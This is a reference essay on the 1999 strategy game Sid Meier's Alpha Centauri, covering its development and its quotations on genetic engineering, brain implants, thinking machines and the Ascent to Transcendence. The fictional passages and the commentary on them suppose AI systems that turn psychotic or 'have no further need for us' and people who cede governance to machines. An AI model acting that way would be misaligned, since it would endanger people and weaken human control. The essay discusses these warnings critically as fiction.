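# Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri: Its Quotations on Artificial Intelligence and the Ascent to Transcendence

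## How the game was made and how it tells its story, 1996 to 1999

The American studio Firaxis made *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri*, a turn-based strategy game that Electronic Arts published in February 1999. It belongs to the 4X genre, named for exploring, expanding, exploiting and exterminating. The player leads one of seven rival factions of human colonists on Chiron, a world in the Alpha Centauri system that the colonists call Planet. The player founds bases, fights or bargains with the other factions, and funds research along a technology tree, in which each new discovery requires earlier ones.

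The first discoveries are near-future science. Later ones include brain-computer implants and self-aware machines, and at the end the colonists can merge their minds with the intelligence of Planet. When a discovery arrives, a voice reads a short passage, often from an imaginary book by one of the faction leaders. Readers interested in AI still quote this 1999 strategy game because the passages contain arguments about thinking machines and altered humans in a few sentences each, and the speakers disagree.

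### Leaving MicroProse

The three founders of Firaxis came from MicroProse, the Maryland company where Sid Meier had designed *Civilization*, a game that runs from the first cities to the space age. Brian Reynolds was the main designer and programmer of its sequel, *Civilization II*, and Jeff Briggs produced it and wrote the music. The Digital Antiquarian's *Alpha Centauri*, Jimmy Maher's June 2025 history of the game, puts the sequel's budget at well under a million dollars. MicroProse by then belonged to Spectrum Holobyte, a company best known for flight simulators, and the merged business had lost $57.8 million in two years. Reynolds recalls in a long interview, Arcade Attack's *Brian Reynolds (MicroProse/Firaxis)*, that managers forecast worldwide lifetime sales of only 38,000 copies for *Civilization II*. The game went on to sell millions. Reynolds and Briggs decided they could do better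 on their own, and they persuaded Meier, the one whose name publishers knew, to come with them.

Briggs left in May 1996, Reynolds in June and Meier in July, spacing out their departures to avoid the appearance of a mutiny. Meier took his old code with him, but their former employer kept the rights to *Civilization*, so the new studio could not make a *Civilization III*. One way to win the earlier games was to send a spaceship to Alpha Centauri, and neither game showed what happened after it arrived. If the new studio made a game about that, with Meier's name on the box, buyers would recognize it as a successor.

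Brian Reynolds was the game's main designer, although it carries Sid Meier's name. Meier's own project in those years was *Gettysburg!*, a game about the American Civil War released in October 1997. In *Brian Reynolds*, an early 1998 interview for a fan site, LDespot asked how the "Sid Meier" branding related to Reynolds's job. Reynolds answered that he did most of the central design and programming and made most of the major creative decisions, while Meier played the prototypes and offered ideas. He called the branding a "stamp of approval". Hardcore Gaming 101's *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri* goes further and describes Meier's involvement as passing. Reynolds told GameStar, a German games magazine, in 2019 that he had been the workhorse who would make the sequels publishers wanted, which left Meier free to experiment. The studio had no experienced writer, so Reynolds took on the story himself.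 Lines from the game that are credited to Meier are almost certainly not by him.

### A colony with nobody to fight

Reynolds began in the summer of 1996, playing around with a map editor. Firaxis worked without a long design document. The team built a crude playable version, kept what was fun, changed the rest and played again. Reynolds told Arcade Attack that the game was still "dry" after about a year. He had carried over the methods of the history games and given the technologies more scientific names. Players of *Civilization* already know why the wheel matters, but they have no such feeling about monopole magnets or superstring theory.

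The Digital Antiquarian attributes the trouble to the plot. The drama of *Civilization* came from competition between peoples, and a single party of enlightened settlers on an empty world has nobody to compete with. Meier had tried prototypes of the same idea years earlier and dropped them. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since a list of abstract inventions needs characters who want or fear them.

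Reynolds turned to science fiction for help. He told GameStar that he had pretended to be a historian for *Civilization II*, and that it now seemed time to pretend to be an author. His partners let him write a story, although Meier disliked scripted stories in games and thought players should make their own. At MicroProse, people who proposed plot and characters had generally met resistance.

One conflict he added was with Planet. Its red fungus works as a vast neural network, and mindworms emerge from it in swarms, paralyzing people with terror and burrowing into their brains. The attacks get worse as the colonists build and pollute, and the network eventually turns out to be capable of thought. Chris Pine, who made the game's map of Planet, kept the fungus connected across the continents so that the geography would match the story.

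The other conflict is among the humans. In the story Reynolds settled on, war and environmental ruin have wrecked Earth, and its last people may well be dead by the time the colonists wake. Their ship, the *Unity*, malfunctions on arrival. Someone murders the captain, and the passengers split up by ideology and land separately. Michael Ely, the multimedia producer, told this part in 35 weekly episodes on the game's website before release. The seven leaders are:

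- Lady Deirdre Skye, a Scottish activist, whose Gaia's Stepdaughters want to live in harmony with Planet.
- Chairman Sheng-ji Yang, ruler of the strictly collectivist Human Hive.
- Academician Prokhor Zakharov of the University of Planet, who thinks unfettered research will cure what ails society.
- CEO Nwabudike Morgan, a Namibian businessman and the free-market head of Morgan Industries.
- Colonel Corazon Santiago, who commands the survivalist soldiers of the Spartan Federation.
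- Sister Miriam Godwinson, an American minister and social psychologist, leader of the fundamentalist Lord's Believers.
- Commissioner Pravin Lal, an Indian surgeon and diplomat, whose Peacekeepers hold to human rights and the United Nations Charter.

The game's rules reflect the faction leaders' beliefs. In one entry of *An Interview with Brian Reynolds* (Reynolds, 1999), a series of designer's diaries for GameSpot, the producer Tim Train explained how the team balanced the factions. The University researches quickly, but its citizens riot and its open networks are easy for spies to enter. The Believers get an attack bonus for their fanaticism but research slowly, which encourages their player to take technology by force. The Gaians can capture mindworms and use them as troops. Train wanted these traits to suggest a strategy without locking a player into it. The leaders also react to the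 player's form of government, becoming friendlier if it matches their principles and more hostile if it does not. A player therefore learns Morgan's and Godwinson's opinions by dealing with them as neighbors, long before paying much attention to their books.

It is unclear how much of this was planned from the start. In his diary entry of June 1998, Reynolds presented the game as a deliberate "future history" that began with near-future technologies because good science fiction thrives on constraint. In later interviews, he described a desperate rescue. The diary was meant to interest buyers in an unfinished game, so he was unlikely to dwell on desperation there, and his later account includes awkward details that nobody had a reason to invent. The near-future science probably came before the people.

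### The reading behind the writing

Before Reynolds joined MicroProse in 1991, he was a graduate student in philosophy, theoretically working toward a doctorate, as he put it to Arcade Attack. He drifted away from his studies over one winter while writing a demonstration program to send to game companies. In *Designer Notes 38*, a podcast by the game designer Soren Johnson, he talked about his feelings toward the philosophy department at Berkeley. He told GameStar that his philosophy training was useful when he wrote the seven factions and their ideologies. His other subject, European history, had helped him with the earlier games.

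The manual, some 250 pages long, names seven authors who inspired him and sorts their books by what he took from them.

| What the manual credits | Books |
|---|---|
| Alien life | Frank Herbert, *The Jesus Incident* and *Hellstrom's Hive*; Vernor Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep*; Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, *The Mote in God's Eye* |
| Future technology and science | Kim Stanley Robinson, *Red Mars*; Greg Bear, *Slant*; Stephen R. Donaldson, *The Real Story* |
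| People at odds with each other | Frank Herbert, *Dune*; Greg Bear, *Anvil of Stars* |

*The Jesus Incident* matters most for the plot. In it, humans try to settle a planet that shows signs of a mind of its own and does not want them there. The Digital Antiquarian considers Herbert the main inspiration for the whole game, and Reynolds more or less agrees. He told GameStar that his largest influences were that novel and the *Dune* books, with the intrigues of *Dune* inspiring the factions and their diplomacy. During development, he often wished he was making a *Dune* game. Vinge argued that greater-than-human intelligence would end our ability to foresee what follows, an idea known as the technological singularity, but the manual credits his novel for its aliens.

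### How a quotation reaches the player

The player's bases collect energy, and part of it goes to research. After some turns, the research produces a discovery, such as Biogenetics early in the game. The game announces it, and an actor reads a passage aloud while the text appears on the screen with the speaker's name and usually a book title. The books credited to the game's leaders are fictional. Other passages come from real writers, including Aristotle and Nietzsche, and some of these carry a credit to the Datalinks, the colonists' shared store of human knowledge.

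Biogenetics lets a base build Recycling Tanks, a mundane and useful facility. When the player finishes the first one, a second passage plays, in which Yang declares it "every citizen's final duty to go into the tanks". Young, in *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri as Cultural Critique*, a student paper for a course on gender and computer games, reads this as dark humor that shows the colonists recycling everything, including themselves. The player thus learns something about Yang and about burial on Planet by completing a routine building.

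Players learn about the world from fragments like this over a whole game, with no narrator to put them in order. Each technology has prerequisites, so some passages always come before others, but the player chooses the route between them, and it changes from game to game. When GameStar asked Reynolds what he liked best about the finished game, he named the setting and the short quotations that built it up. He was much less fond of playing it.

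The interludes are longer texts that appear when the player reaches certain milestones, and they put the player into the scene as "you". In an early one, the leader walks alone through the corridors of headquarters, skimming security reports on mindworm attacks, and considers placing sensors near the bases most at risk, which is partly a hint about how to play. The one plot that stays the same in every game, the slow waking of Planet, also unfolds in the interludes.

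The films reward players for completing secret projects, large undertakings that only one faction can finish and that benefit the whole faction. Reynolds had used short films the same way for the equivalent "wonders" in *Civilization II*. Ely directed the new films and cast the voices of the leaders. Much of the live footage came from *Baraka*, a wordless 1992 documentary, so the films often show the future of Planet as real crowds and landscapes with a leader's voice over them. According to Reynolds, the films were a huge expense for a game of this kind. He remembers the whole budget as around $3.5 million.

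Every player hears the same quotations, whichever faction they lead, so someone playing the Believers still hears Zakharov. The Digital Antiquarian suggests that each passage goes to the leader most likely to approve of the discovery. That is true of synthetic fuel, where Morgan is pleased that "we can corner this market once again". It is not true of the brain implants that Young discusses, where a leader gives a bleak warning about the technology the player has just acquired. Rival leaders comment on related developments at different points in the technology tree, so a player who stops at any one of them has heard only one side of a dispute.

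Quoting a line on its own hides this, as when Young takes a character's question about whether sacred life can allow no improvement as a summary of the designers' opinion on genetic research. But in Apolyton's *SMAC*, a fan-site interview from around the time of release, Reynolds said he wanted players to try their own vision of the future against competing ones, and that he designed the leaders as "interesting foils" for that purpose.

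The rules are less balanced than the quotations. As Young also points out, the ominous brain implants are among the most powerful technologies of the middle game. A player who heeds the warning and avoids them will fall behind one who uses them.

### What Reynolds said he wanted

Reynolds said that one attraction of making the game was the chance to put philosophy into it. He also told LDespot that the fiction in recent science fiction games was "pretty cheesy", and he thought a coherent history of the future could do better.

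Reynolds gave his fullest statement about values in the diary of June 1998. In the design at that time, players would take a ruthless, moderate or idealistic position on economics, religion, health care, education and several other matters. A ruthless leader could raise a large, cheap, badly trained army by conscription, and an idealistic one could pay for a small force of skilled volunteers. Tight control of the information networks kept spies out, while open networks made people more creative but left the faction exposed. Reynolds wrote that the team had "gone out of our way to avoid promoting a single 'right' answer".

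His reason had as much to do with games as with ethics. Meier had taught him that a good game is a series of interesting decisions, and a decision with one correct answer only tests whether the player can guess what the designer wanted. If Zakharov had been simply right and Godwinson simply wrong, the game would have been weaker both as a moral argument and as a game. Some of the balance between the leaders exists because all seven factions had to be worth playing, which is a reason to be careful about treating it as a considered philosophical position.

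In the designer's notes at the back of the manual, Reynolds argues in his own voice for space travel. He compares Earth to a single basket holding all of humanity's eggs, more precarious than ever, and asks whether people are "content to stew in our collective juices" while the planet runs out of resources. "The stars are waiting for us," he writes. The argument is an odd fit for a story in which the settlers murder their captain before they land and then go to war over how to live.

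## What the quotations say about thinking machines and altered humans

Passages about machines and altered humans appear throughout the technology tree. No character sets out a full theory, and each argument is only a few sentences long. Fans have copied the passages into several lists, which differ in small ways that rarely affect the meaning. Civilization Wiki, for example, omits an "and" from one of Godwinson's lines that TV Tropes, a fan-edited encyclopedia of storytelling devices, keeps. A fan compiling a guide to the game's world reported in *dialog from smax*, a thread on Apolyton's forum, that the game's own text files are incomplete.

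### Yang on the body

Biogenetics, one of the first discoveries, comes with a passage from Chairman Yang's *Dynamics of Mind*. He grants that life is sacred but says it rests on a stream of codes much like the frames of a video, and asks, "Does the sacred brook no improvement?" In the quotation for Bio-Engineering, he no longer calls life sacred. He says that the genetic code is "a chemical process and nothing more", as are people, and that anyone who refuses a useful tool because it reminds them of death has crippled themselves for nothing.

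The first argument is reasonable but limited, since calling life sacred does not settle whether a doctor should repair a faulty gene. The second would justify doing anything to a person as well as to a genome, since both are made of chemicals. Yang seems to accept this. When a base finishes the first Genejack Factory, he presents a worker engineered so that "he can desire nothing except to perform his duties", and asks, "How can you tyrannize someone who cannot feel pain?" An obvious reply is that the wrong came earlier, when Yang's engineers removed the part of the brain the worker would have needed to object.

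The game's rules do not fully support Yang either. According to Alpha Centauri Wiki's *Helpx.txt*, a fan-corrected copy of the in-game help, the Genejack Factory raises a base's mineral output by half but also adds a drone, the game's term for a discontented citizen, and makes the base more vulnerable to enemy mind control. Workers who cannot want anything should not be discontented, though the extra drone may be another citizen rather than a genejack.

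Morgan is more cheerful about altering people. When a faction completes the Longevity Vaccine, he says that he plans to live forever but would "settle for a couple thousand years". In a planned economy, the vaccine removes two drones from every base. In a free market, it raises income by half at the base that built it, presumably through sales of the vaccine. A later project, Clinical Immortality, adds a contented citizen at every base and doubles the faction's votes in planetary elections.

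The interludes are gloomier on these subjects. The player's leader spends four weeks of every ten years in a gene therapy tank. A trusted aide also follows a longevity regimen, but an enemy burns the aide to death with a flame gun.

### Zakharov's recipe for consciousness

Yang also provides the quotation for Polymorphic Software, an early computing discovery. He says that "We use crude tools to fashion better tools" and that nobody can skip a step. In his account, people make the tools. Academician Zakharov goes further in the quotation for Pre-Sentient Algorithms, where he describes a process that runs on its own output.

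In the passage, from his book *The Feedback Principle*, he describes feeding values, which he calls "sense data", into a function of any complexity. The next step is to square the result and put it back into the function with new sense data, and to keep doing this forever. He says this gives you the "fundamental principle of human consciousness."

Zakharov gives no formula, but a very simple version is possible. If the function only adds its two inputs, and the sense data is always the same number, c, then each value x becomes x² + c. This is only one reading of the passage, and it leaves out the changing input he asks for, but it can be worked through on a pocket calculator. If x starts at 0, the outcome depends entirely on c.

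| c | Values after the starting 0 | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 26 | Grows without limit |
| −1 | −1, 0, −1, 0 | Alternates forever |
| −1.9 | −1.9, 1.71, 1.02, −0.85, −1.18 | Stays between −1.9 and 1.71 but remains irregular |

In the last row, a one-line rule with no randomness produces a sequence that looks random. The squaring matters because, if Zakharov had said to multiply the result by a fixed number instead, the sequence could only have stood still, grown, settled toward one value or alternated between two.

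Squaring and adding also produces the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, if c can be a complex number. In the quotation for Gene Splicing, Zakharov explains that genes do not specify every neuron in the brain and instead describe "the underlying fractal pattern which creates them". Reynolds probably had a similar idea in mind when he wrote the passage about consciousness.

The example shows that feedback can produce complexity, but not that it produces awareness. Nobody supposes that the calculator is having experiences. Changing sense data makes the process a little more like a mind, because the current value then carries traces of what came before. This is a crude sort of memory, but weather has it too. Feedback might be necessary for consciousness, but Zakharov offers no reason to think that it is enough.

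The writing is more careful in one interlude, where a scientist treats self-awareness as a separate discovery from the basic feedback loop of cognition. He tells the player's leader that Planet's fungus has this loop, with a signal jumping from one creature to the next. When the leader asks whether it has become aware of itself, he replies that it is difficult to say and suggests a state more like dreaming.

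### Lal and the implants

In the quotation for Neural Grafting, from *Man and Machine*, Commissioner Lal writes as someone who has used a brain implant. His thoughts reach the machine, just as the doctor behind the device intended, but he cannot shake the fact "that thoughts cross back". The machine's way of sensing enters his dreams, and he describes it as "Dark. Rigid. Cold. Alien." He concludes that evolution is at work, but "just what is evolving remains to be seen".

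Lal's evidence is his own bad dreams, which a new implant might give anyone. The worry behind them is harder to dismiss. An implant that only carried commands outward would work like a keyboard, but one that also carries signals inward can change the person giving the commands. That same person has to judge whether the change is for the worse, so after enough change, Lal's assurance that he felt fine would be weak evidence that he was.

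Lal seems to object to being influenced in his sleep, when he can neither examine the influence nor refuse it. Influence alone cannot be his objection, because books and teachers change people too.

In the later quotation for Mind/Machine Interface, Lal worries about other people. He writes in his *Report on Human Rights* that the device's inventors promise "a new era of genius" while power brokers install it by force "to violate the sanctity of unwilling human minds". He accuses the power brokers of creating a "private army of demons". He is objecting to the lack of consent, and an enforceable ban on forced implants would answer that objection. The ban would not help the dreamer of the earlier passage, who seems to have agreed to the operation, and it would be just as necessary if his dreams meant nothing.

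Lal does not object to every alteration of human life. In the quotation for Biomachinery, he recalls taking a single cell from the body of the woman he loved, "perhaps to love her again". The Spartans treat the subject as barracks humor in the quotation for the Cyborg Factory, a limerick about a handsome cyborg named Ace whose "special enhancement" frightens women away.

In the rules, Neural Grafting allows each military unit to have two special abilities, according to Alpha Centauri Wiki's *Technology (Advanced)*. Mind/Machine Interface unlocks the Thinker, a specialist who replaces the Librarian. The Librarian and the Thinker each add three points to research, according to the wiki's list of specialists, but the Thinker also adds one point of psych, the resource that keeps citizens content.

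Players create specialists by taking citizens off their ordinary work, and the game has no rule about whether the citizens agree. If Lal's forced installations were happening in every base, the player would see only the extra point of psych.

### Godwinson and the nanorobots

Sister Miriam Godwinson is the game's main critic of thinking machines, although she does not object to technology as such. In the quotation for Information Networks, an early technology, she says the faithful need not cower before progress. Evil lurks in the datalinks as it once lurked in the streets, she says, but "it was never the streets that were evil". On this view, the danger comes from people, and a network is only another place where they can do harm.

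She can no longer say that in the quotation for Industrial Nanorobotics, because the colonists are about to give the machines minds. In *We Must Dissent*, she writes that humanity has already turned over all its critical industries and material resources to "these lumps of silver and paste". She asks, "And now we propose to teach them intelligence?" and wonders what people will do when the machines wake up one day and "announce that they have no further need for us".

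It is a good question, but she does not explain why a nanorobot that became intelligent would also develop purposes of its own, or why those purposes would conflict with ours. It is also not obvious that something would endanger us just because it didn't need us.

In the Nano Factory quotation, Colonel Santiago describes pouring out canisters of industrial nano-paste, adding a programming device and stepping well back. In under an hour, the paste turns whatever is nearby into a small factory, a hovertank or "enough rifles to equip a regiment". The machines of this world could therefore do harm, but the quotations so far give no reason why they would want to.

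Godwinson's point about dependence is stronger, and it holds even if the machines don't want anything. If people have handed over every critical industry and forgotten how to run it, a fault, an enemy's sabotage or a bad update could be as disastrous as a rebellion. Intelligence makes this worse mainly because people tend to trust capable machines with more. Godwinson mentions dependence before the awakening, but readers are likely to remember the awakening.

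### Software with a childhood

In the quotation for Digital Sentience, Bad'l Ron, a "Wakener" at Morgan Polysoft, one of Morgan's companies, says that his firm has mostly stopped writing software for specific tasks. "We now teach the software how to learn," he explains, and it molds itself around its task during a "primary bonding process". Because the feedback never really ends, a "polysentience", his word for one of these minds, may be "a priceless jewel or a psychotic wreck" after ten years. He says the early bonding, "the childhood, if you will", has the most far-reaching consequences.

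Ron claims that the makers of such software no longer decide its behavior line by line, and can only arrange the experiences that shape it. If that is right, inspecting the instructions before release will not reveal what the program will do in year ten. He also claims that early experience matters more than later experience, but this does not follow from the first claim. A system that learns continuously might just as well overwrite what it learned early, and Ron himself says that the feedback continues. He speaks from experience in the trade and does not compare good and bad upbringings.

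Ron also sounds strikingly calm for someone whose company knows that some of its products become psychotic after ten years in service. He treats the problem as ordinary variation in temperament. His account still gives Godwinson an explanation she lacked, since a bad childhood could make a machine dangerous without anyone designing it to be.

Neither of them addresses what people might owe to a machine that has become conscious, or to one ruined by its makers' carelessness. Lady Deirdre Skye comes closest, in a line written for the tabletop role-playing supplement *GURPS Alpha Centauri*, not the computer game. She describes history as progress toward a point where "nothing that thinks can be said to be alien to us", as quoted in *Gaia’s Stepdaughters*, a fan-made list of the quotations on Apolyton.

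### The Self-Aware Colony

The discovery of Self-Aware Machines gives the colonists what Godwinson feared. Reynolds paired it with a passage from the philosopher Immanuel Kant instead of one by a colonist. The game quotes Godwinson again when a faction completes the Self-Aware Colony, a secret project that gives the faction's bases a mind of their own. "Will we next create false gods to rule over us?" she asks. "How proud we have become, and how blind."

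The title of her book, "We must dissent", also appears in the project's film. A contributor to *Nightmare Fuel*, a TV Tropes page where fans collect the game's frightening parts, found the words chilling and compared the film to the "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement" of Vernor Vinge's novels, in which the devices around people police them.

That fits the project's effect in the rules. It halves the energy a faction spends on maintaining its facilities. If the faction's form of government allows police, every base also counts as having one extra police unit, which suppresses drones. The colony never disobeys the player. In the help file's entries for facilities, secret projects and forms of society, no thinking machine turns on its owners.

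The nearest thing to a penalty comes with Cybernetic society, a form of government available late in the game. Its citizens hand many governing tasks to "artificially intelligent computers". A faction that adopts it gains two points each in efficiency, research and harmony with Planet, but loses three in tolerance for police. According to the help text, the risk of unrest comes from workers the computers have displaced.

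The loss can also cancel the Self-Aware Colony's extra police unit. A faction with an ordinary police rating of zero drops to −3, where it cannot use police at all. Choosing a Police State raises the rating to −1, which allows one unit. Another secret project, the Network Backbone, removes the drawback altogether, so a player with both projects can have computers in the government and automated police in every base.

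The absence of a rebellion in the rules is mostly evidence about what makes a playable game, so it doesn't refute Godwinson. A secret project takes a lot of resources to build, and few players would build it again if it turned against them. Reynolds also wanted to avoid a single right answer, and a robot uprising would have supplied one.

The warning about nanorobots is that the machines will stop cooperating, which never happens under the game's rules. The warning about false gods is that people will choose to obey them, which Godwinson blames on human pride. This could happen even if the machines kept cooperating, because people might stop questioning a colony that worked perfectly, kept the peace and cost half as much to run.

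### The warnings beside AI in 2026

Ron's description is close to how companies now make AI models, though the comparison is this reference's own and nothing suggests that Reynolds was making a forecast. Developers train a model on examples and then train it further to give it a character, without knowing in advance how far that character will carry over to new situations. Ron's firm has a similar difficulty, because its software bonds around one task and may still turn out a wreck ten years later.

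Godwinson's warning about false gods bears on how many decisions people should hand over to such models. One cautious answer would be to let machines carry out tasks but never govern. Godwinson would probably accept the distinction but doubt that it holds for long. Her nanorobots were given only tasks, but these included every critical industry, and people who depend on a machine for all of those may find it hard to overrule. Cybernetic society makes the distinction even harder to draw, because its citizens hand over the tasks of governing.

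## Joining a larger mind: the Ascent to Transcendence and the Cybernetic Consciousness

Sister Miriam Godwinson warned against gods that people might build. The mind that wakes at the end of the game is a living ecosystem that was on Planet long before the colonists. The colonists change it, first by forcing their knowledge into it and then by joining it.

### The hundred-million-year cycle

Fungus has dominated life on Planet since about Earth's Lower Paleozoic, hundreds of millions of years ago. Each spore acts as a synapse, and every hundred million years or so the network grows large enough to become sentient. The same change kills most other life on Planet, including the animals that maintain the fungus. Each time, the new mind becomes intelligent enough to prevent the disaster just too late to do so, and after "a brief season of godhood" it starves and returns to something like sleep.

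Skye gives a short version of this in the quotation for Sentient Econometrics. The full account is in Firaxis Games' *Backstory Interludes* (1999), the text file of the game's interludes and epilogues. This copy comes from the expansion, but a copy of the original game's file on the text-comparison site Diffchecker contains the same story of the cycle and its ending.

Planet's mind first reaches the player's leader in dreams, as a presence the leader calls Voice. It finds "who" a difficult concept, since it has never met anyone else. It later explains that human thoughts are bringing on the "growth dream", which will kill most animals and possibly all the people. The leader sets aside preserves for native life, but Voice says these can only slow the growth, and kindly promises to remember the leader in the next cycle.

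In one conversation, Voice asks whether human "nodes" think together, as worms and fungus do. The leader replies that each human is an independent creature. Voice is relieved, because it has just "pruned" several large settlements and did not want to reduce the leader's ability to think. As a mind made of spores, Voice thinks losing a few nodes matters only if the rest think less well afterward, and it does not understand that each node was a person.

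### The Voice of Planet

The colonists' answer is a secret project that connects the fungus to the datalinks. It is called the Voice of Planet, or the Voice of Alpha Centauri in the interludes, and any faction can build it. The interludes have one version for a player who ordered the work and another for a player who has only heard rumors of it.

When the growth begins, the leader keeps Voice talking while typing a password. A program then uses the power of every reactor on the planet to send the entire contents of the datalinks into the fungus in a single burst. Voice tells the leader to wait and then screams. In the project's quotation, Zakharov calls this a last attempt to save humanity from "an awakening alien god". The interlude uses nearly the same words but adds that the leader feels "a twinge of guilt".

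The leader who ordered the project has some reason to feel guilty. The leader thinks of it as a prosthetic aid for Voice but has not mentioned it to her. Commissioner Lal accused power brokers of forcing machines on unwilling human minds, and the colonists do much the same to Planet's mind, though they have the excuse that they are about to die.

The burst stops the fungus's critical growth. The colonists' technicians report that the network, which already had far more connectivity than their most powerful AI, must now be orders of magnitude beyond it. The mind returns speaking fluent English and says the colonists may call it Planet. It thanks the leader for the gift and explains that its earlier form lacked the "bandwidth" to recognize the significance of humans.

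The story relies on the assumption that a mind that knew everything humans know would decide to spare them, but it is not obvious why it would. The datalinks presumably include the wars and pollution that ruined Earth, and in the quotation for the Aerospace Complex, Planet asks whether humans are "an insidious cancer which must be excised". Knowing more could have led Planet to either answer. Planet had already been friendly to at least one human, so the burst may have let it extend that friendship to the rest, but the interludes do not include this explanation.

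### The Ascent

Planet has postponed its metamorphosis but cannot do so forever. The scientist who studied the fungus proposes that most humans upload their personalities into Planet's mind when the change comes, a plan he calls the Ascent to Transcendence. His own body wore out several years earlier, and he has moved his personality into an AI network. He now appears as a hologram of a healthy man's head, aged about fifty.

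People who want to keep their bodies may do so. Generators on the ground and in orbit will protect embryos, sleeping humans and large areas of the surface. The scientist believes the plan can prevent the dieback and says Planet agrees, but he never explains how adding human minds would keep the fungus from starving. The generators seem a more likely reason the plan would work, since they preserve other life through the change.

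He then says that anyone can have "virtual immortality" inside the planetary mind, but the catch is that only a few will join its dominant personality. He predicts that Planet will choose the group that prepares best and fastest. The leader replies, "In that case, what are we waiting for!"

This gives the factions a reason within the story to race, as the rules already require. The Ascent is a secret project, so only one faction can finish it, and finishing it wins the game. The Voice has to be built first. The quotation for Threshold of Transcendence, the technology that unlocks these last projects, is from Plato.

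A player can also win by conquering every rival who is not an ally, by winning votes from three-quarters of the population, or by cornering the energy market, but only Transcendence breaks the cycle. After a conquest, the Planetmind "remains a significant challenge". After a diplomatic victory, the leader takes charge of an orbiting headquarters of 100,000 people while the fungus spreads again below "with an almost devious cleverness".

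### Skye's last quotations

In the quotation for the Ascent itself, Skye writes that humans and Planet are "bright children of the stars" and will celebrate consciousness for ten billion years, until "our thoughts turn again to the beginning". Her "we" includes both herself and Planet, whereas in the passages where Voice and Skye first talk, "we" means Planet alone and Skye is "earthdeirdre".

The quotation for Transcendent Thought is "Eternity lies ahead of us, and behind. Have you drunk your fill?" It comes from a book that is mostly telepathic dialogue. *Gaia's Stepdaughters* counts Planet as a co-author of that book, so Planet may be the one asking the question.

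The question recalls two earlier quotations. In the one for Industrial Base, Morgan says that resources exist to be consumed and that his generation should "chew and eat our fill". In the Gaian prayer for the Weather Paradigm, a secret project, the speaker promises to accept Planet's mysteries as gifts, and at the end the sky opens and she drinks her fill. By the end, Skye's view seems to have won, since people receive eternity as a gift from Planet, though they had to use every reactor they owned to get it.

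The Digital Antiquarian describes the ending as humanity overcoming its estrangement from its surroundings, and notes that many players find a strong environmentalist message in the game. The epilogue complicates that reading, because a million orbits later the merged mind is enclosing its star to capture 90 percent of the radiation. This would address Morgan's complaint, in another quotation, that Alpha Centauri wastes nearly all its energy. The mind has also moved the planet slightly farther out and removed some gases from the air so that human visitors can breathe.

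The epilogue also retains Reynolds's stated message that people should travel to the stars. In it, some of the transcended humans have resumed interstellar travel and resettled Earth.

### Whether it is a technological singularity

The game uses "singularity" in its physics sense in the names of two technologies, Controlled Singularity and Singularity Mechanics, and of a secret project, the Singularity Inductor. In the quotation for that project, Zakharov wonders what happens beyond an event horizon. Nobody in the interludes calls the Ascent a singularity, but the scientist does call the new mind a "dawning superintelligence".

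Vernor Vinge's idea is that an intelligence greater than ours appears, and we can no longer foresee what happens afterward. The intelligence need not be a computer, so a planet of fungus could qualify. Such an intelligence plainly appears in the game. Engineering also matters, because the planet's mind says the human burst "bootstrapped" it to a higher level.

The second part is more doubtful. The epilogue, set a million years later, is fairly easy to follow. The mind wants more energy, looks after its gardens and plans for when its star leaves the main sequence. An ambitious human engineer might have the same goals. In the story, this is because the player's former leader now directs all of the planning. A game may also have to end with something its players can understand.

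The mind makes one enormous leap because humans push it, and then holds back its own growth to wait for them, rather than improving itself in a runaway process. It had woken many times before without anyone's help, and each time it fell asleep again. The Ascent is therefore a singularity only in a loose sense. The evidence that Reynolds took it from Vinge is weak, because his manual credits Vinge's novel for alien life, and Herbert is a closer model for the sentient planet.

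### What happens to the people

Much in the story supports the hopeful reading of the ending. Humans and Planet both escape extinction, and people can refuse the upload. The leader, Voice and the prankish scientist all remain distinguishable within the merged mind. Some of the immortals take bodies again for a while because they miss risk and adventure. The people who live in the gardens call their home Eden.

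The epilogue is less cheerful for a player whose rival completed the Ascent. Planet invited the rival to join its dominant self, while the player's leader spent a decade or more moping in the "Undermind", a strange virtual reality, as "a lost spirit unable to die". Voice finally finds the leader and offers command of a ship, the *Prodigal Son*, to carry life back to Earth. She does this partly because she wants other minds as allies in the far future.

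The leader wakes on board in a young and mortal body, having left a copy behind in the Planetmind, and decides that this self is "the only real you". The copy could presumably say the same about itself. The same problem applies to the first upload. If copying a personality makes a second person, the people who entered the planetary mind may have died, or gone on living in their old bodies, while someone very like them became immortal.

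Godwinson had already raised a version of this problem about the Bulk Matter Transmitter, a machine that sends things instantly between places. She asked whether it could "transmit and reattach" a soul or would leave a soulless body to wander the world. The question is awkward even for people who don't believe in souls. The scientist seems untroubled by it, but his cheerfulness is not evidence that he is the original, because a good copy would sound the same.

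The other worry is about consent. One faction completes the Ascent for everyone, without a vote, and everyone else must either join the mind or depend on it. The mind keeps the air breathable for the people in Eden. It seems kind, but they can't make it stay kind, and nobody on Planet can choose to go on as before. But the metamorphosis would have come anyway, and a faction that refused to act would also have risked everyone's lives.

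### Aki Zeta-5 and the Cybernetic Consciousness

Apolyton's *SMAX*, a fan-site collection of material on the *Alien Crossfire* expansion, includes the companies' announcement of September 28, 1999, that the expansion would begin shipping on October 19. *Alien Crossfire* added seven factions to the original seven. One of the new factions, the Cybernetic Consciousness, offers another way to join a larger mind, through machines.

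Prime Function Aki Zeta-5, a Norwegian research assistant who became a cyborg, leads the Cybernetic Consciousness. *Sid Meier’s Alpha Centauri Alien Crossfire*, the expansion's manual, lists the faction as "Cybernetic Consciousness (Cyborgs)". Its members are humans merged with machines, and it has bases and populations like every other faction, so it is not a society founded by an AI.

The cyborgs are efficient and good at research, but their population grows slowly. When they capture a base, they may take a technology from its owner, even if the players switched off such theft at the start of the game. This suits a faction that grows by absorbing what others know. Cybernetic society, one of the original game's choices for a future society, is also strong in efficiency and research.

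In one of her quotations, Aki Zeta-5 offers to trade the "right-brain" half of humanity for greater logic. Taken literally, this trade would not make anyone more logical, because ordinary reasoning uses both sides of the brain. Some functions do rely more on one side, as language does on the left in most people, but brain imaging has not found that logical people have a generally stronger left side or creative people a stronger right.

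She may only mean feeling and intuition, which makes the offer more interesting. Logic can work out how to reach a goal but cannot supply one, so a person who cared about nothing could reason perfectly and still have no reason to do anything. Aki Zeta-5 evidently still wants things, such as more research and more of other people's technology, so either she has kept some of what she offers to give up or someone else has chosen her goals.

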